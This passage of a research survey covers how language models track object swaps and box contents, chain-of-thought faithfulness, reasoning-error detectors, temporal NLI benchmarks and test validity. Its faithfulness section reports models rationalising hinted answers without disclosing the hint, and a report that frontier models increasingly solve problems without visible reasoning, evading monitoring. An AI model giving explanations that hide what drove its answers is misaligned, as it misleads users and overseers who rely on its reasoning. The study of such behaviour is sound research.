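The two methods also fail differently on long sequences. Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to a certain length, usually close to the training length, and then got worse quickly. The parity models still got the parity right at lengths where they no longer got the arrangement right. The tree-like models started getting both wrong at the same length, but they generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity models did.

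Chance partly determines which method a model learns, much as it determined how well the hundred BERT models did on HANS. Some models that differed only in the order of their training data learned different methods. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the tree-like method and the parity method. Pythia models usually learned the tree-like method if they had already trained on ordinary text and the parity method if they had not. Models first trained to predict parity alone went on to learn the parity method.

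These experiments show that transformers can learn to combine permutations efficiently, but the models were all small and trained specifically for the task. The researchers leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language. The evidence is also indirect, because a different method could leave similar traces.

### How larger models link objects to owners and boxes

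Before a model can follow any changes, it has to represent who has what at the start, which researchers call binding. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) proposes that a model gives an owner and their object matching internal labels, called binding IDs, and later uses these labels to find the object. When the researchers swapped the positions of two objects' internal representations, the model still matched each object with its original owner.

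*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) later found that nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, used more than one method to find an object. They could use its place in the order of the text, but this worked well only near the beginning and end, and the signal was blurred in the middle. They therefore also used links between words and direct pointers to the answer.

In the box test, a small set of attention heads does much of the object tracking. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) identified such a set, called a circuit, in Llama-7B. Vicuna-7B, a fine-tuned version, used roughly the same circuit to do the task better. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic also had the circuit, but they needed extra components to reach their full accuracy.

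These studies mostly leave out state changes, which are what make tracking difficult. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) included them in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, which examined how three released models, Gemma-2-2B, CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B, handle the box test. They asked whether a model updates the contents of the boxes as it reads or works out the answer only once it reads which box the question is about.

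Researchers trained one set of probes to read where each object was and another to read whether an object was in the box that the question asked about. Both used the model's activations at the last word before the answer. In CodeLlama-13B, the first set's accuracy stayed below 30% on objects mentioned in the text, where chance was about 12%. The second set's accuracy was close to 90%, where chance was about 50%. The box's earlier contents also didn't appear in earlier layers than its final contents. They would have if the model applied the changes one after another. The model seems to gather everything relevant to one box at once, when the question makes clear which box matters.

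Tang and colleagues found that when someone takes an object out of a box, the model attaches a kind of "removed" tag to the object, which makes the model less likely to name it later. But the tag that affects the answer doesn't record which box the object came from. This does no harm in the original test, where each object occurs only once, but it should cause errors when an object with the same name is still in another box.

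To check this, they wrote three kinds of item that the original test lacks. The figures show how often the models wrongly treated the object as gone:

| Item | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text says to remove a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each contain a pill, and someone removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| Someone removes a peach from Box 1 and then puts it in Box 0 | 62% | 1% |

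The first item might look like a mistake, because the text tells someone to remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it. The other two are ordinary, and CodeLlama failed on more than half of the items like them. Erasing the tag brought back the missing object in 73% of CodeLlama's failures with the two pills, but in only 24% of those with the peach. The peach item also requires the model to track that the peach went into Box 0 after it was removed.

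The results are good evidence that the tag matters, because the researchers predicted the errors from what they had seen inside the model. They also show that a model can score well on the box test by using a shortcut. The larger model mostly avoids one of the three errors, so it may also use methods that the smaller one lacks.

The models Tang and colleagues studied didn't combine changes step by step across layers, whereas those Li, Guo and Andreas studied did something close to that. Tang and colleagues suspect the tasks' wording explains the difference. The box test names the object in every instruction, so a model can search the text for objects connected with the box. A swap puzzle usually names only the people, so that search wouldn't be enough. The findings on boxes may therefore not apply to swaps, even in the same model.

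### Other model designs

A recurrent network reads a text in order and updates a fixed-size memory after every token, which seems well suited to tracking. However, classic recurrent networks are slow to train because each update depends on the previous one. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba simplify the update so that training can run in parallel. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) showed in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that this simplification gives the models the same limit as transformers. They also found that a small change to the design removes that limit.

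Newer designs differ in whether an update can reverse a sign. Suppose the memory contains *x* = 5 and *y* = 3. Swapping them leaves the sum at 8 but changes the difference *x* − *y* from 2 to −2, which is impossible for an update that can only keep or shrink a number. Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent design, multiplies one direction in its memory, such as *x* − *y*, by 1 − β at each step. This factor is never negative if β is limited to values between 0 and 1, but it can reach −1, and so swap *x* and *y*, if β can go up to 2.

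*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested whether this helps in practice. Its benchmark, StateBench, has four levels. In the easiest, a variable never changes after it gets a value. In the next, it can receive new values. In the third, its new value depends on its old one, as in *x* = *x* + 5. In the hardest, variables can also swap values. The researchers trained models of 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 changes and tested them on up to 64,000:

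| Design | First three levels | Swaps, at lengths seen in training | Swaps, on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Worse beyond the training lengths | Not fully learned | Fails |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 1 | Perfect at every length | Learned | Worse at once |
| Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 | Perfect at every length | Learned | Works up to about ten times the training length |

Hybrids of the two designs behaved much like Gated DeltaNet. The recurrent designs are clearly better here, but even the best of them did not learn a general method for swaps. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) reports low accuracy on permutations of five objects for all its models, which were trained on sequences of length 128 and tested on length 512. StateBench may be easier because its hardest level also overwrites some variables with new values, so their earlier history no longer matters.

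Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) found a similar advantage with more natural training data in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*. They presented the permutations as computer code that sometimes prints the values of its variables. Recurrent designs that can track permutations did well, while transformers still failed. But these parallel designs could do worse than classic recurrent networks when some of the changes weren't visible in the text.

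Much of this advantage seems to disappear with ordinary training, so a design that can represent swaps will not necessarily learn to follow them from general text. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* also compares Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter transformer, with a hybrid version that includes Gated DeltaNet layers with β up to 2. Neither had special training for the task. Both did well when variables never changed and reached about 90% when variables received new values, but on swaps they scored at chance at every length.

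### The leading models of 2026

Outside researchers can only test the answers of the leading commercial models, because the companies don't release the models' internal workings. The results depend heavily on the test. On StateBench, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models did well on the two easier levels but fell to chance on the two harder ones when the input was between about 10,000 and 64,000 tokens long.

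Lee found better results on documents in which five people swap rooms 1,000 times. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each solved all five documents by reasoning, without running code. Opus typically wrote about 25,000 tokens of reasoning per document. Four other models solved none. Five documents are a small sample, and in one of them everybody ended up back in their own room. The two tests also differ in wording and length, and perhaps in how long the models reasoned, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

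Lee's other experiments suggest that models have more trouble combining changes than reading them. Without visible reasoning, the small Qwen3.5-0.8B gave the right arrangement in 296 of 299 tests after one permutation, but in only 2 of 299 after two. Lee then trained a small classifier to read each permutation from the model's internal numbers and used an ordinary program to combine them. In a first run on 299 texts of 43,687 permutations each, the classifier made no mistakes. In a repeat on 299 new texts, it misread one permutation, the 278th in its text, and every later arrangement in that text was wrong.

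## Whether written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. A chain of thought on a swap puzzle can look like the calculation that produced the answer without being faithful, because the model could have reached the answer another way and then written steps that lead to it.

The text alone often doesn't show whether the written reasoning produced the answer or was made to fit an answer the model was already likely to give. In one case, a model ruled out a morning swim for Tiffany because she was at the library in the evening. Either explanation could account for that error.

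### Prompts that hint at an answer

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models cues that favored a particular answer but had nothing to do with the question. They used 13 BBH tasks, including the free-time puzzles and the three-object swap puzzles. In one version, the right answer to every solved example in the prompt was option (A). In another, the user suggested that a particular option was correct. GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0 wrote out their reasoning before answering, and the cues lowered accuracy across the tasks by as much as 36 percentage points.

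The two versions of a question differed only in the hint, so when the answer changed, the hint must have caused the change. A faithful explanation would have mentioned the hint. According to *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024), a later paper that Turpin co-wrote, the models changed their reasoning to justify the hinted answer without mentioning the hints.

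Chua and colleagues tried more kinds of hint on GPT-3.5, using questions about general knowledge, logic and common sense. They always hinted at a wrong option and measured how much more often the model chose it than it did without the hint:

| Hint | Increase in the hinted answer |
|---|---|
| The prompt contains an argument for the wrong option | 67 points |
| A black square marks the right option in each example and a wrong one in the question | 52 points |
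| The prompt includes the same question with a wrong answer | 36 points |
| The user suggests the wrong option | 23 points |
| The prompt adds an irrelevant fact about an option's first letter | 14 points |

They then read 1,040 answers that matched a hint, from GPT-3.5 and two retrained versions of it. GPT-3.5's answers mentioned the user's suggestion in 4% of cases and the argument in 4%, and never mentioned the other hints.

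One of the retrained versions learned to give the same reasoning with and without a user's suggestion. This cut the effect of such suggestions from 23 points to 3, but it did not make the explanations more complete, because the retrained model never mentioned the suggestions.

Models trained to reason at length are more likely to acknowledge what influenced their answers. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) used questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, with hints such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". When a hint changed its answer, DeepSeek-R1 described the influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025), reasoning models mentioned easy and medium hints more often than other models did, but both kinds rarely mentioned the difficult,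 more subtle ones.

On most questions, a reader can't spot a hint's influence by checking the argument. In an example from Chua and colleagues, GPT-3.5 reasoned without a hint that an oil spill reduces the nutrients available to plants, but with a hint it reasoned that oil breaks down and adds nutrients. Both arguments sound plausible. By the researchers' count, 27% of GPT-3.5's responses to MMLU questions were coherent arguments for the hinted wrong answer.

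A swap puzzle leaves much less room for this. Suppose a hint points to the blue book in the earlier example, where Claire ends with the green one. A model that writes out every state can reach "blue" only by getting a swap wrong or by contradicting its own last line. A program would detect either error, but it could not show that the hint caused it. If the hint pointed to the green book, every step could be correct and the model might still have taken its answer from the hint.

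### Checking every written state

Each swap in an object-tracking task has one correct result, so a program can work out every intermediate state and compare it with what the model wrote. A program can check each interval in a temporal-sequence puzzle in a similar way. An argument about a HANS pair, like those Yuan and colleagues collected, has no fixed series of steps to check.

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, published data that can be used to count two kinds of mismatch between reasoning and answer: right answers after a wrong step, and wrong answers after steps that are all correct. They had Google's PaLM 2 solve BIG-bench problems step by step, and for each of four tasks they picked 255 solutions with a wrong answer and 45 with a right one. At least three people then marked the first wrong step in each solution. These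 annotators agreed almost perfectly on the swap puzzles.

Subtracting one count from the other gives the minimum number of mismatches:

| Task | Solutions with a wrong answer | Solutions with a wrong step | Minimum number of mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap puzzles | 255 | 260 | 5 right answers after a wrong step |
| Sorting words | 255 | 266 | 11 right answers after a wrong step |
| Logical deduction | 255 | 294 | 39 right answers after a wrong step |
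| Arithmetic | 255 | 238 | 17 wrong answers with no wrong step |

On logical deduction, at least 39 of the 45 right answers came after a wrong step, so a right answer there was very poor evidence of sound reasoning. On the swap puzzles, at least 5 of 45 (11%) did. Some of those errors may have been harmless. A model that mixes up Alice's and Bob's books after the last swap can still be right about Claire's. In other cases, the model may have made a lucky guess among a few options.

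Models have become better at finding such errors themselves. Given a whole swap solution, GPT-4 found the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, 62% of the time. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports 92% for OpenAI's o3 and 95% for the open model QwQ-32B. However, GPT-4 had already reached 91% in 2023 when Tyen and colleagues had it reason about each step separately.

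### Detectors of faulty reasoning

Developers would like an automatic way to flag bad reasoning when they don't know the right answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* used the swap puzzles, among other problems, to test whether existing detectors respond to the reasoning or only to the final answer.

Five models attempted each puzzle ten times, writing out their steps. The researchers then either replaced every final answer with the correct one or deleted the lines that stated it. The steps stayed the same, so a detector that judges steps should still be able to tell which replies were originally wrong.

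The scores below give the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong reply as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 50% is guessing. RACE is an existing detector that compares the reasoning in several replies and checks whether it fits the answer. TRACT is the paper's own:

| Model that solved the puzzles | RACE, correct answer inserted | RACE, answer deleted | TRACT, either change |
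|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 55% | 77% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 68% | 60% | 54% |
| Llama 3 70B | 48% | 52% | 60% |
| Nemotron 30B | 28% | 76% | 84% |
| Nova Pro | 41% | 47% | 45% |

RACE's scores for Nemotron ranged from 28% to 76% even though the steps were identical, so they depend heavily on the ending. At 28%, RACE usually rated wrong replies as more trustworthy than correct ones.

TRACT counts features such as question marks, hedging words and the length of steps, and measures how many words the ten replies have in common. It doesn't check who holds what. Its scores don't change between the two conditions because it deletes the answer lines before counting. Its accuracy is a better test of the method than this stability, and it ranged from 84% for Nemotron to slightly below chance for Nova Pro. Hesitant or rambling steps are a sign of trouble in some models but not in others.

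The labels also reflect only whether each reply's original answer was right, so a reply that reached the right answer after a wrong step was labeled right. On swap puzzles, the researchers could have used a program to check every state, which would have shown directly whether the detectors find faulty steps.

### Replacing a step

Even a fully correct list of states could be a by-product of a calculation the model did outside the written steps. Researchers test whether the answer depends on the steps by changing one and letting the model continue.

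Tyen and colleagues tried to repair mistakes by removing the first wrong step and everything after it, having PaLM 2 write a different step, and letting it finish. On the swap puzzles, 44% of the wrong answers became right. When they chose the step at random, only 20% did, so the choice of step made a large difference to the answer.

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, did the reverse and inserted mistakes. In this task, four boxes contain the letters A to D, and the model writes the contents of all four after each swap. Xin replaced one of these lines with a different arrangement, as in this example:

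| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | A | B | C | D |
| After boxes 1 and 2 swap | B | A | C | D |
| After boxes 2 and 3 swap | B | C | A | D |
| False line put in place of the last one | D | C | A | B |
| After boxes 3 and 4 swap, if the model uses the false line | D | C | B | A |
| After boxes 3 and 4 swap, if it ignores the false line | B | C | D | A |

The two possible continuations differ, so a program can tell whether the model used the false line. Xin tested 25 open models on puzzles with 2 to 24 swaps, and also had them answer without writing any steps. These are the results for the Qwen3 chat models, with chance at about 4% for the answers without steps:

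| Model | Continued from the false line | Right without steps, two swaps | Right without steps, four or more swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 85% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 91% | 46% | 5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 94% | 45% | 5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99.6% | 58% | 4% |

The larger models almost always continued from the false line, and no model for which Xin reports the rate returned to the true arrangement more than 6% of the time. They also couldn't solve the longer puzzles without writing out steps, so for these models the written lines were part of the calculation.

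The smallest model usually lost track of the letters even when nobody changed its steps, so its 18% doesn't mean that it had a hidden method. On puzzles where its steps had been correct up to the change, it followed the false line 44% of the time.

The strict format may have raised the figures for the larger models. Three worked examples showed one swap and one arrangement per line, which left no natural place for noting an error in the previous line. Xin also switched off Qwen3's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering.

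Earlier experiments had suggested the opposite. According to Xin, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut, corrupted and paraphrased chains of thought in 2023 and found that larger models depended on them less on many tasks. Xin's explanation is that a model doesn't need to write out the steps when a problem is easy enough for it. The two-swap puzzles were becoming that easy for the 14-billion-parameter model.

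What counts as an easy problem for a model keeps changing. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve problems without visible steps. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did so on maths problems that take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes at most for earlier models.

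### Reasoning models that recover

Von Recum and colleagues altered the reasoning of nine models trained to think at length and found that the models usually recovered. Their logic problems came from five BBH tasks, including the seven-object swap puzzles, and all nine models had already solved each problem. At five points in each chain of thought, the researchers made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, inserting a paragraph from Wikipedia or rewording everything written so far. Each model then continued from each altered text eight times.

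In most cases, the models still solved nearly all the problems in at least five of the eight attempts. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least well, and early changes did more damage than late ones.

Xin's changes were of a different kind, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with Xin's. A wrong step added to the end of a chain leaves the correct earlier steps in place, so the model can go back to them. Xin's models could recover only by redoing every swap from the start, in a format that discouraged it, while the reasoning models could write "Wait" and check.

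The models recovered by writing more, so their recovery does not show that the steps were only for display. After researchers inserted a Wikipedia paragraph, the reasoning was on average more than three times its original length. Small changes in wording also affected the results. When the researchers inserted the opening of an unrelated chain of thought near the beginning, adding the word "Wait" raised the share of logic problems that models mostly got right by about 20 percentage points. Rewording the steps without changing their meaning lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. The reworded versions contained fewer expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style.

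### Useful steps and complete explanations

A written step can therefore be useful to a model without fully describing the model's computation. Someone adding long numbers on paper needs the carried digits, but those digits don't show how the person added 7 and 8. Similarly, a model may need the line listing who has which book for its next step, but that line doesn't show how the model applied the swap.

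Xin similarly distinguishes whether the answer depends on the written steps from whether those steps disclose everything that influenced it. The first can be true without the second. Suppose a hint leads a model to misreport one swap, and the model then reasons correctly from that false step to the hinted answer. Changing the step would change the answer, but the written steps would not mention the hint.

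A tester could use swap puzzles to examine both at once. The tester could add a hint toward a wrong answer, have a program find and correct the first false state in the model's written steps, and let the model continue from there. If the model then gave the right answer, the hint had probably affected the answer through the written steps. If it still gave the hinted answer, the steps had not determined it.

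## Time and tracking questions as tests of entailment

A tester can turn a swap puzzle into an NLI item by using its story as the premise and a possible answer as the hypothesis. Suppose the premise is "Alice has the red ball, Bob has the blue ball and Claire has the green ball. First Alice and Bob swap balls, then Bob and Claire swap balls." The first swap gives Bob the red ball, and the second gives it to Claire. The premise therefore entails "At the end, Claire has the red ball" but not "At the end, Alice has the red ball."

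Apart from "at the end", both hypotheses use only words from the premise, so word overlap doesn't distinguish them. The two stricter HANS rules even favour the wrong hypothesis, because "Alice has the red ball" is a complete clause of the premise, while "Claire has the red ball" doesn't appear in it as an unbroken string of words.

There are nine hypotheses of this kind, one for each combination of person and ball. Three are true, since Alice ends with the blue ball, Bob with the green one and Claire with the red one. A solver that rejected all nine would get six right, so a tester should use equal numbers of true and false hypotheses. Random guessing would then be right 50% of the time, compared with 33% for the original question.

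The new format also makes it easy to ask about the middle of the story, for example with "After the first swap, Bob has the red ball." *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) argues that one question at the end of a story tests only the final state. A full record of the state after every sentence would also show whether a model changes the right facts at the right moments and leaves the others unchanged.

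Free-time puzzles are just as easy to convert into entailment questions, but the conversion doesn't remove any shortcut in the puzzle. In the puzzle about Tiffany, the true hypothesis would be that she went swimming between 10am and 12pm, and the false ones would name the three intervals in which witnesses saw her elsewhere. A solver could still get all four right by accepting only the interval that the premise doesn't mention.

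### Datasets that put time into NLI form

In *Temporal and Aspectual Entailment*, Kober, Bijl de Vroe and Steedman (2019) used NLI items about time to test whether models can identify what follows from "Jane is going to London" and from "Jane has gone to London". The models' internal representations contained a good deal of information about the verb forms, but the models failed at inferences that depend on what the forms mean.

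Vashishtha, Poliak and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Reasoning in Natural Language Inference*, built a much larger collection of about 1.1 million pairs. They used a program to generate hypotheses from texts in which people had marked the order or length of events. For example, it paired "We waited until 2:25 PM and then left" with "The waiting started before the leaving started", which follows. For an event that takes minutes, it produced two true hypotheses (longer than a second, shorter than an hour) and two false ones (shorter than a second, longer than an hour).

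They then tested three versions of RoBERTa, one trained on MNLI, one on the new pairs without their premises, and one on the complete new pairs.

| Dataset | Pairs | Always the commonest label | Trained on MNLI | Trained on new pairs, hypothesis only | Trained on complete new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration, UDS-Time | 504,136 | 50.0% | 50.3% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| Order, UDS-Time | 562,944 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 71.2% | 80.2% |
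| Order, TempEval3 | 27,240 | 54.6% | 54.9% | 63.3% | 54.6% |
| Order, TimeBank-Dense | 11,910 | 50.5% | 51.0% | 68.8% | 94.6% |
| Order, RED | 5,578 | 52.5% | 53.0% | 52.5% | 80.6% |

Training on MNLI didn't help on any of the five. The duration pairs are a poor test of inference, since the premise adds only three points to the hypothesis-only score. A rule that picks the usual label for each wording of the time limit, such as "longer than a second", already scores 80.2%. Vashishtha and colleagues suggest this is because about 28% of the training events last minutes. RoBERTa probably gained the next 11 points by learning how long particular events usually take, which is real knowledge but doesn't come from the premise.

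On TimeBank-Dense, by contrast, including the premise raises the score by 26 points, so those pairs do require reading it. On TempEval3, the model scored lower with the complete pairs than with the hypotheses alone. Its score on the complete pairs exactly matches the score from always choosing the most common label, so it had probably learned to give every pair the same label.

*An Overview Of Temporal Commonsense Reasoning and Acquisition* (2023) makes nearly the opposite criticism of the collection, that the premise may state the answer outright. This is a problem for a test of common sense about time, but an NLI item is supposed to test what the premise says.

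Two later benchmarks for language models include temporal NLI among other tasks. For *TRAM*, Wang and Zhao (2023) selected 282,144 pairs from SNLI and MNLI by searching for words like "tomorrow", "decade" and "postpone". GPT-4 scored 90.7% and human experts scored 92.0%, while chance is 33.3%. The gap between GPT-4 and the experts means little, because the models answered about 200 of these questions and the experts at most 50.

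A pair can contain a time word without its answer depending on time. In the example Wang and Zhao print, the premise is that a woman would have consulted the speaker this morning but had no chance to, and the hypothesis is that she would have done so if she had had the chance. "This morning" is in both sentences and doesn't affect the answer. Their main results don't include a hypothesis-only model, which would be useful because the pairs come from the two datasets where Gururangan and colleagues found many clues to the answer in the hypotheses.

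Chu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *TIMEBENCH*, used pairs that consist of little but dates and durations. One premise is "On 28th May 1967, I graduated" and its hypothesis is "Before 23rd October 1920, I graduated", which is a contradiction. These are the scores on the three kinds of pair, with a few solved examples in the prompt:

| Solver | Order | Duration | Duration with different units |
|---|---|---|---|
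| People | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| GPT-4 | 85.3% | 73.3% | 53.3% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 92% | 84% | 64% |

World knowledge can't help with these pairs, and the two sentences differ in little more than the date. But the main results don't include a hypothesis-only model either, and the hypothesis alone could contain a clue to the answer here too. If a program draws all the dates from the same range, a hypothesis with "before" and a very early date will usually be false, whatever the premise.

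In *ChronoSense*, Islakoglu and Kalo (2025) checked whether models used a different shortcut, prior knowledge of the history. Each item gives the years of two events and asks whether a certain relation holds between them, such as whether the fourth cholera pandemic (1863 to 1875) took place entirely before World War II. The relations are the thirteen that the computer scientist James Allen defined to cover every way two time intervals can be arranged, including "during", "overlaps" and "meets". The stated relation holds in half of the items.

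To see how much that knowledge helps, Islakoglu and Kalo also replaced the names with "Event A" and "Event B". GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87% to 78%, which suggests its accuracy depended partly on memorized facts, though the letters may also have made the sentences harder to follow. Phi-3-mini, a much smaller model, was slightly more accurate with the letters.

### A HANS-like test in Chinese and Japanese

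Of these datasets, the closest to HANS is the one in *LLMs Struggle with NLI for Perfect Aspect* (Lu, Jin and Yanaka, 2025). It has 1,350 pairs in each of two languages, generated from templates. In one pair, the premise is that when Taro graduates next year, Hanako will already have quit her job, and the hypothesis is that Hanako has already quit. The hypothesis doesn't follow, because she may still be working today.

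English uses different verb forms, "will have quit" and "has quit", but Chinese uses the same marker, *le*, in both sentences. The Chinese hypothesis is therefore word for word the end of the premise and fits all three HANS heuristics. GPT-4 wrongly accepted all 45 Chinese pairs of this type. It correctly rejected all 45 when the hypothesis also included how long ago Hanako had quit, which was not in the premise. A word-matching program would give the same answers, because the first type has complete overlap and the second adds new words.

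The Japanese results show that overlap explains only part of the errors. In some Japanese pairs, the verb ending changes between premise and hypothesis, and models still accepted the false hypothesis. In one pair, the premise is that Hanako had been dead for three days when Taro came home last week, and the hypothesis is that she has been dead for three days now. GPT-4 never rejected the hypothesis in pairs of this type, and Claude 3.5 rejected it only 2% of the time. Lu and colleagues conclude that the models also don't fully understand what the endings mean.

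GPT-4's overall scores of 80.6% in Chinese and 72.3% in Japanese don't show most of this. Since 945 of the 1,350 pairs are non-entailments, a solver that always answered "non-entailment" would score 70%.

*Jamp*, the Japanese dataset discussed earlier for its disputed labels involving "before", has templates that cover 46 patterns of inference about time. A tester can therefore leave a whole pattern out of training and see whether a model can still handle it.

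### Clues that conversion can add

Converting a task into NLI requires writing false hypotheses, and how they are written can reveal the label, as it did with the crowd workers. Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026) faced this problem in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* when they built HEntailment, a set of 173,460 Hebrew pairs, from existing questions and answers, summaries and paraphrases.

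The true hypotheses took little work to produce, because a summary should follow from its article, and a language model can turn a question and its correct answer into a statement that follows from the passage. To get contradictions, a program edited the true hypotheses, for instance by changing a number, swapping one person's name for another's or replacing an adjective with its opposite. Another language model then threw out edits that were ungrammatical or didn't contradict the premise. For the neutral label, each premise got a hypothesis written for a different document.

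Keinan and Tsarfaty dropped six editing rules, including one that negated the verb, because a classifier that saw only the hypotheses could tell the edited sentences from the originals. They also found that neutral hypotheses from randomly chosen documents were too easy to recognize by topic, so they picked hypotheses on a similar subject instead.

They then trained two hypothesis-only classifiers on equal amounts of data from HEntailment and from HebNLI, a Hebrew translation of MNLI. With chance at 33.3%, a simple word counter scored 40.7% on HEntailment and 47.0% on HebNLI. A neural network scored 42.4% and 57.8%. The converted data thus still contains some clues to the label, but fewer than the translated data.

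Conversion can also produce wrong labels. In a sample of 315 pairs, one Hebrew speaker agreed with 83% of the automatic labels and another with 89%. Contradictions caused the most disagreement, perhaps because the premise may not rule out the changed detail.

Swap puzzles avoid both problems because a program can compute every label and the same hypothesis can be true in one story and false in another. If the earlier story used the same words but had Bob and Claire swap first and then Alice and Bob, Claire would end with the blue ball, and "At the end, Claire has the red ball" would be false. On a test made of such pairs of stories, a hypothesis-only model and a model that ignores word order would each score 50%.

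However, these converted puzzles have no neutral items. The story determines where every ball is, so each false hypothesis contradicts it. To test whether a model can detect that a text leaves something open, the writer would have to leave out a fact. For example, if the only swap in the story is between Bob and "one of the others", the reader can't tell whether Alice still has the red ball.

### The three tests side by side

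| | HANS | Free-time puzzles | Swap puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Entailment or non-entailment | One of four intervals | One of three, five or seven objects |
| Chance level | 50% | 25% | 33%, 20% or 14% |
| Human baseline | 76% for crowd workers, 97% for three linguists | Average rater at least as good as the best model of 2022 | Average rater at least as good as the best model of 2022 |
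| Separates out a named shortcut | Yes, three word-matching rules | No | No |
| Ways to make it harder | New sentence patterns | More people, days and conditions | More people or more swaps |
| Public with answers since | 2019 | 2022 | 2022 |

A program can make the puzzles harder by changing a number. HANS has no such number, and lengthening a premise would add more grammar, so a wrong answer could have causes other than the heuristic. The advantage of HANS is that a tester knows in advance what a particular wrong answer suggests.

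The human baselines are hard to compare because McCoy and colleagues split people's errors by label, whereas an average score on a swap puzzle doesn't show whether the raters lost track of the objects or became impatient.

### Whether the scores measure the skills

In psychology, a construct is something that can't be measured directly, such as openness to experience. A test has construct validity if its scores reflect the construct it is supposed to measure. Kearns applies two classic criteria to language models. Tests of the same skill should give similar results (convergent validity) and agree with one another more than with tests of other skills (discriminant validity). If swap puzzles measure tracking, a model's score on them should be closer to its scores on other tracking tests than to its score on detecting sarcasm.

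To look for such patterns, Kearns collected the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 BBH tasks, with the three sizes of swap puzzle combined into one. Scores on nearly all the tasks were positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.64. Much of this comes from model size, because larger models tend to do better on everything. After Kearns removed the effect of model size on each task, the average was still 0.48.

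The thesis therefore proposes a statistical model in which size affects a few underlying capabilities, and these affect the scores. In simplified form,

*y*ᵢⱼ = *L*ᵢ₁*f*₁ⱼ + … + *L*ᵢ₅*f*₅ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ, with *f*ₖⱼ = *w*ₖ log *n*ⱼ + *ε*ₖⱼ.

Here *y*ᵢⱼ is the score of language model *j* on task *i*, adjusted for guessing, and *f*ₖⱼ is its level of capability *k*. The loading *L*ᵢₖ is how much the task depends on that capability, and *e*ᵢⱼ covers anything specific to the task, such as confusing wording. In the second equation, *n*ⱼ is the number of parameters, *w*ₖ is how strongly size affects the capability, and *ε*ₖⱼ is the part of the capability that size doesn't explain.

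Three of the five capabilities accounted for 91% of the variation that the tasks share. The first mattered most for simple tasks like counting objects, and the second for tasks like recognizing sarcasm or judging causes. The third mattered most for the free-time and swap puzzles and was present mainly in the largest models. Kearns describes this third capability as reasoning in several steps and keeping track of states.

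This is some evidence that the two puzzles have something in common, but the description may not fit, because a free-time puzzle involves no changing state. Performance on the two tasks could also be related because models became able to solve both at about the same level of general ability, or because both are stories followed by lettered options. The test program took the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability, so the models wrote no reasoning, and the result may not hold for models that do.

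Kearns also tested whether the capabilities predict scores on a task not used to estimate them. For each task, Kearns predicted the top 20% of scores from the lower 80% and the other 18 tasks. The error was largest for the free-time puzzles, at 5.9 compared with an average of 1.2, so the other tasks, including the swap puzzles, predicted these scores poorly. Part of the error may come from the adjusted scale, on which a rise from 98% to 99% on these puzzles counts about 13 times as much as a rise from 60% to 61%.

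A rival method, which doesn't separate size from capabilities, had a higher average error of 1.5, but the difference was not statistically significant. About 70% of the difference comes from the free-time puzzles.

The thesis acknowledges several other limits. The method looks for any pattern in the data, which the researcher then names, so it doesn't test a theory of what the capabilities are. It also can't show that a capability causes a score. BBH's questions are contrived, and a model that solves them may do worse in realistic situations. A further problem is that the thesis assumes seven options for every swap puzzle, so its correction for guessing would credit some ability to a model that only guesses.

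Drożdż and Heilbron argue that doing synthetic tests such as the box test is more like solving a puzzle or running a program than understanding language. Tang and colleagues looked inside models and found that one can do well on the box test without keeping a full record of the boxes. A score can therefore fairly measure how often a model answers such questions correctly but still mislead readers about how it does so.

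### Whether HANS scores carry over

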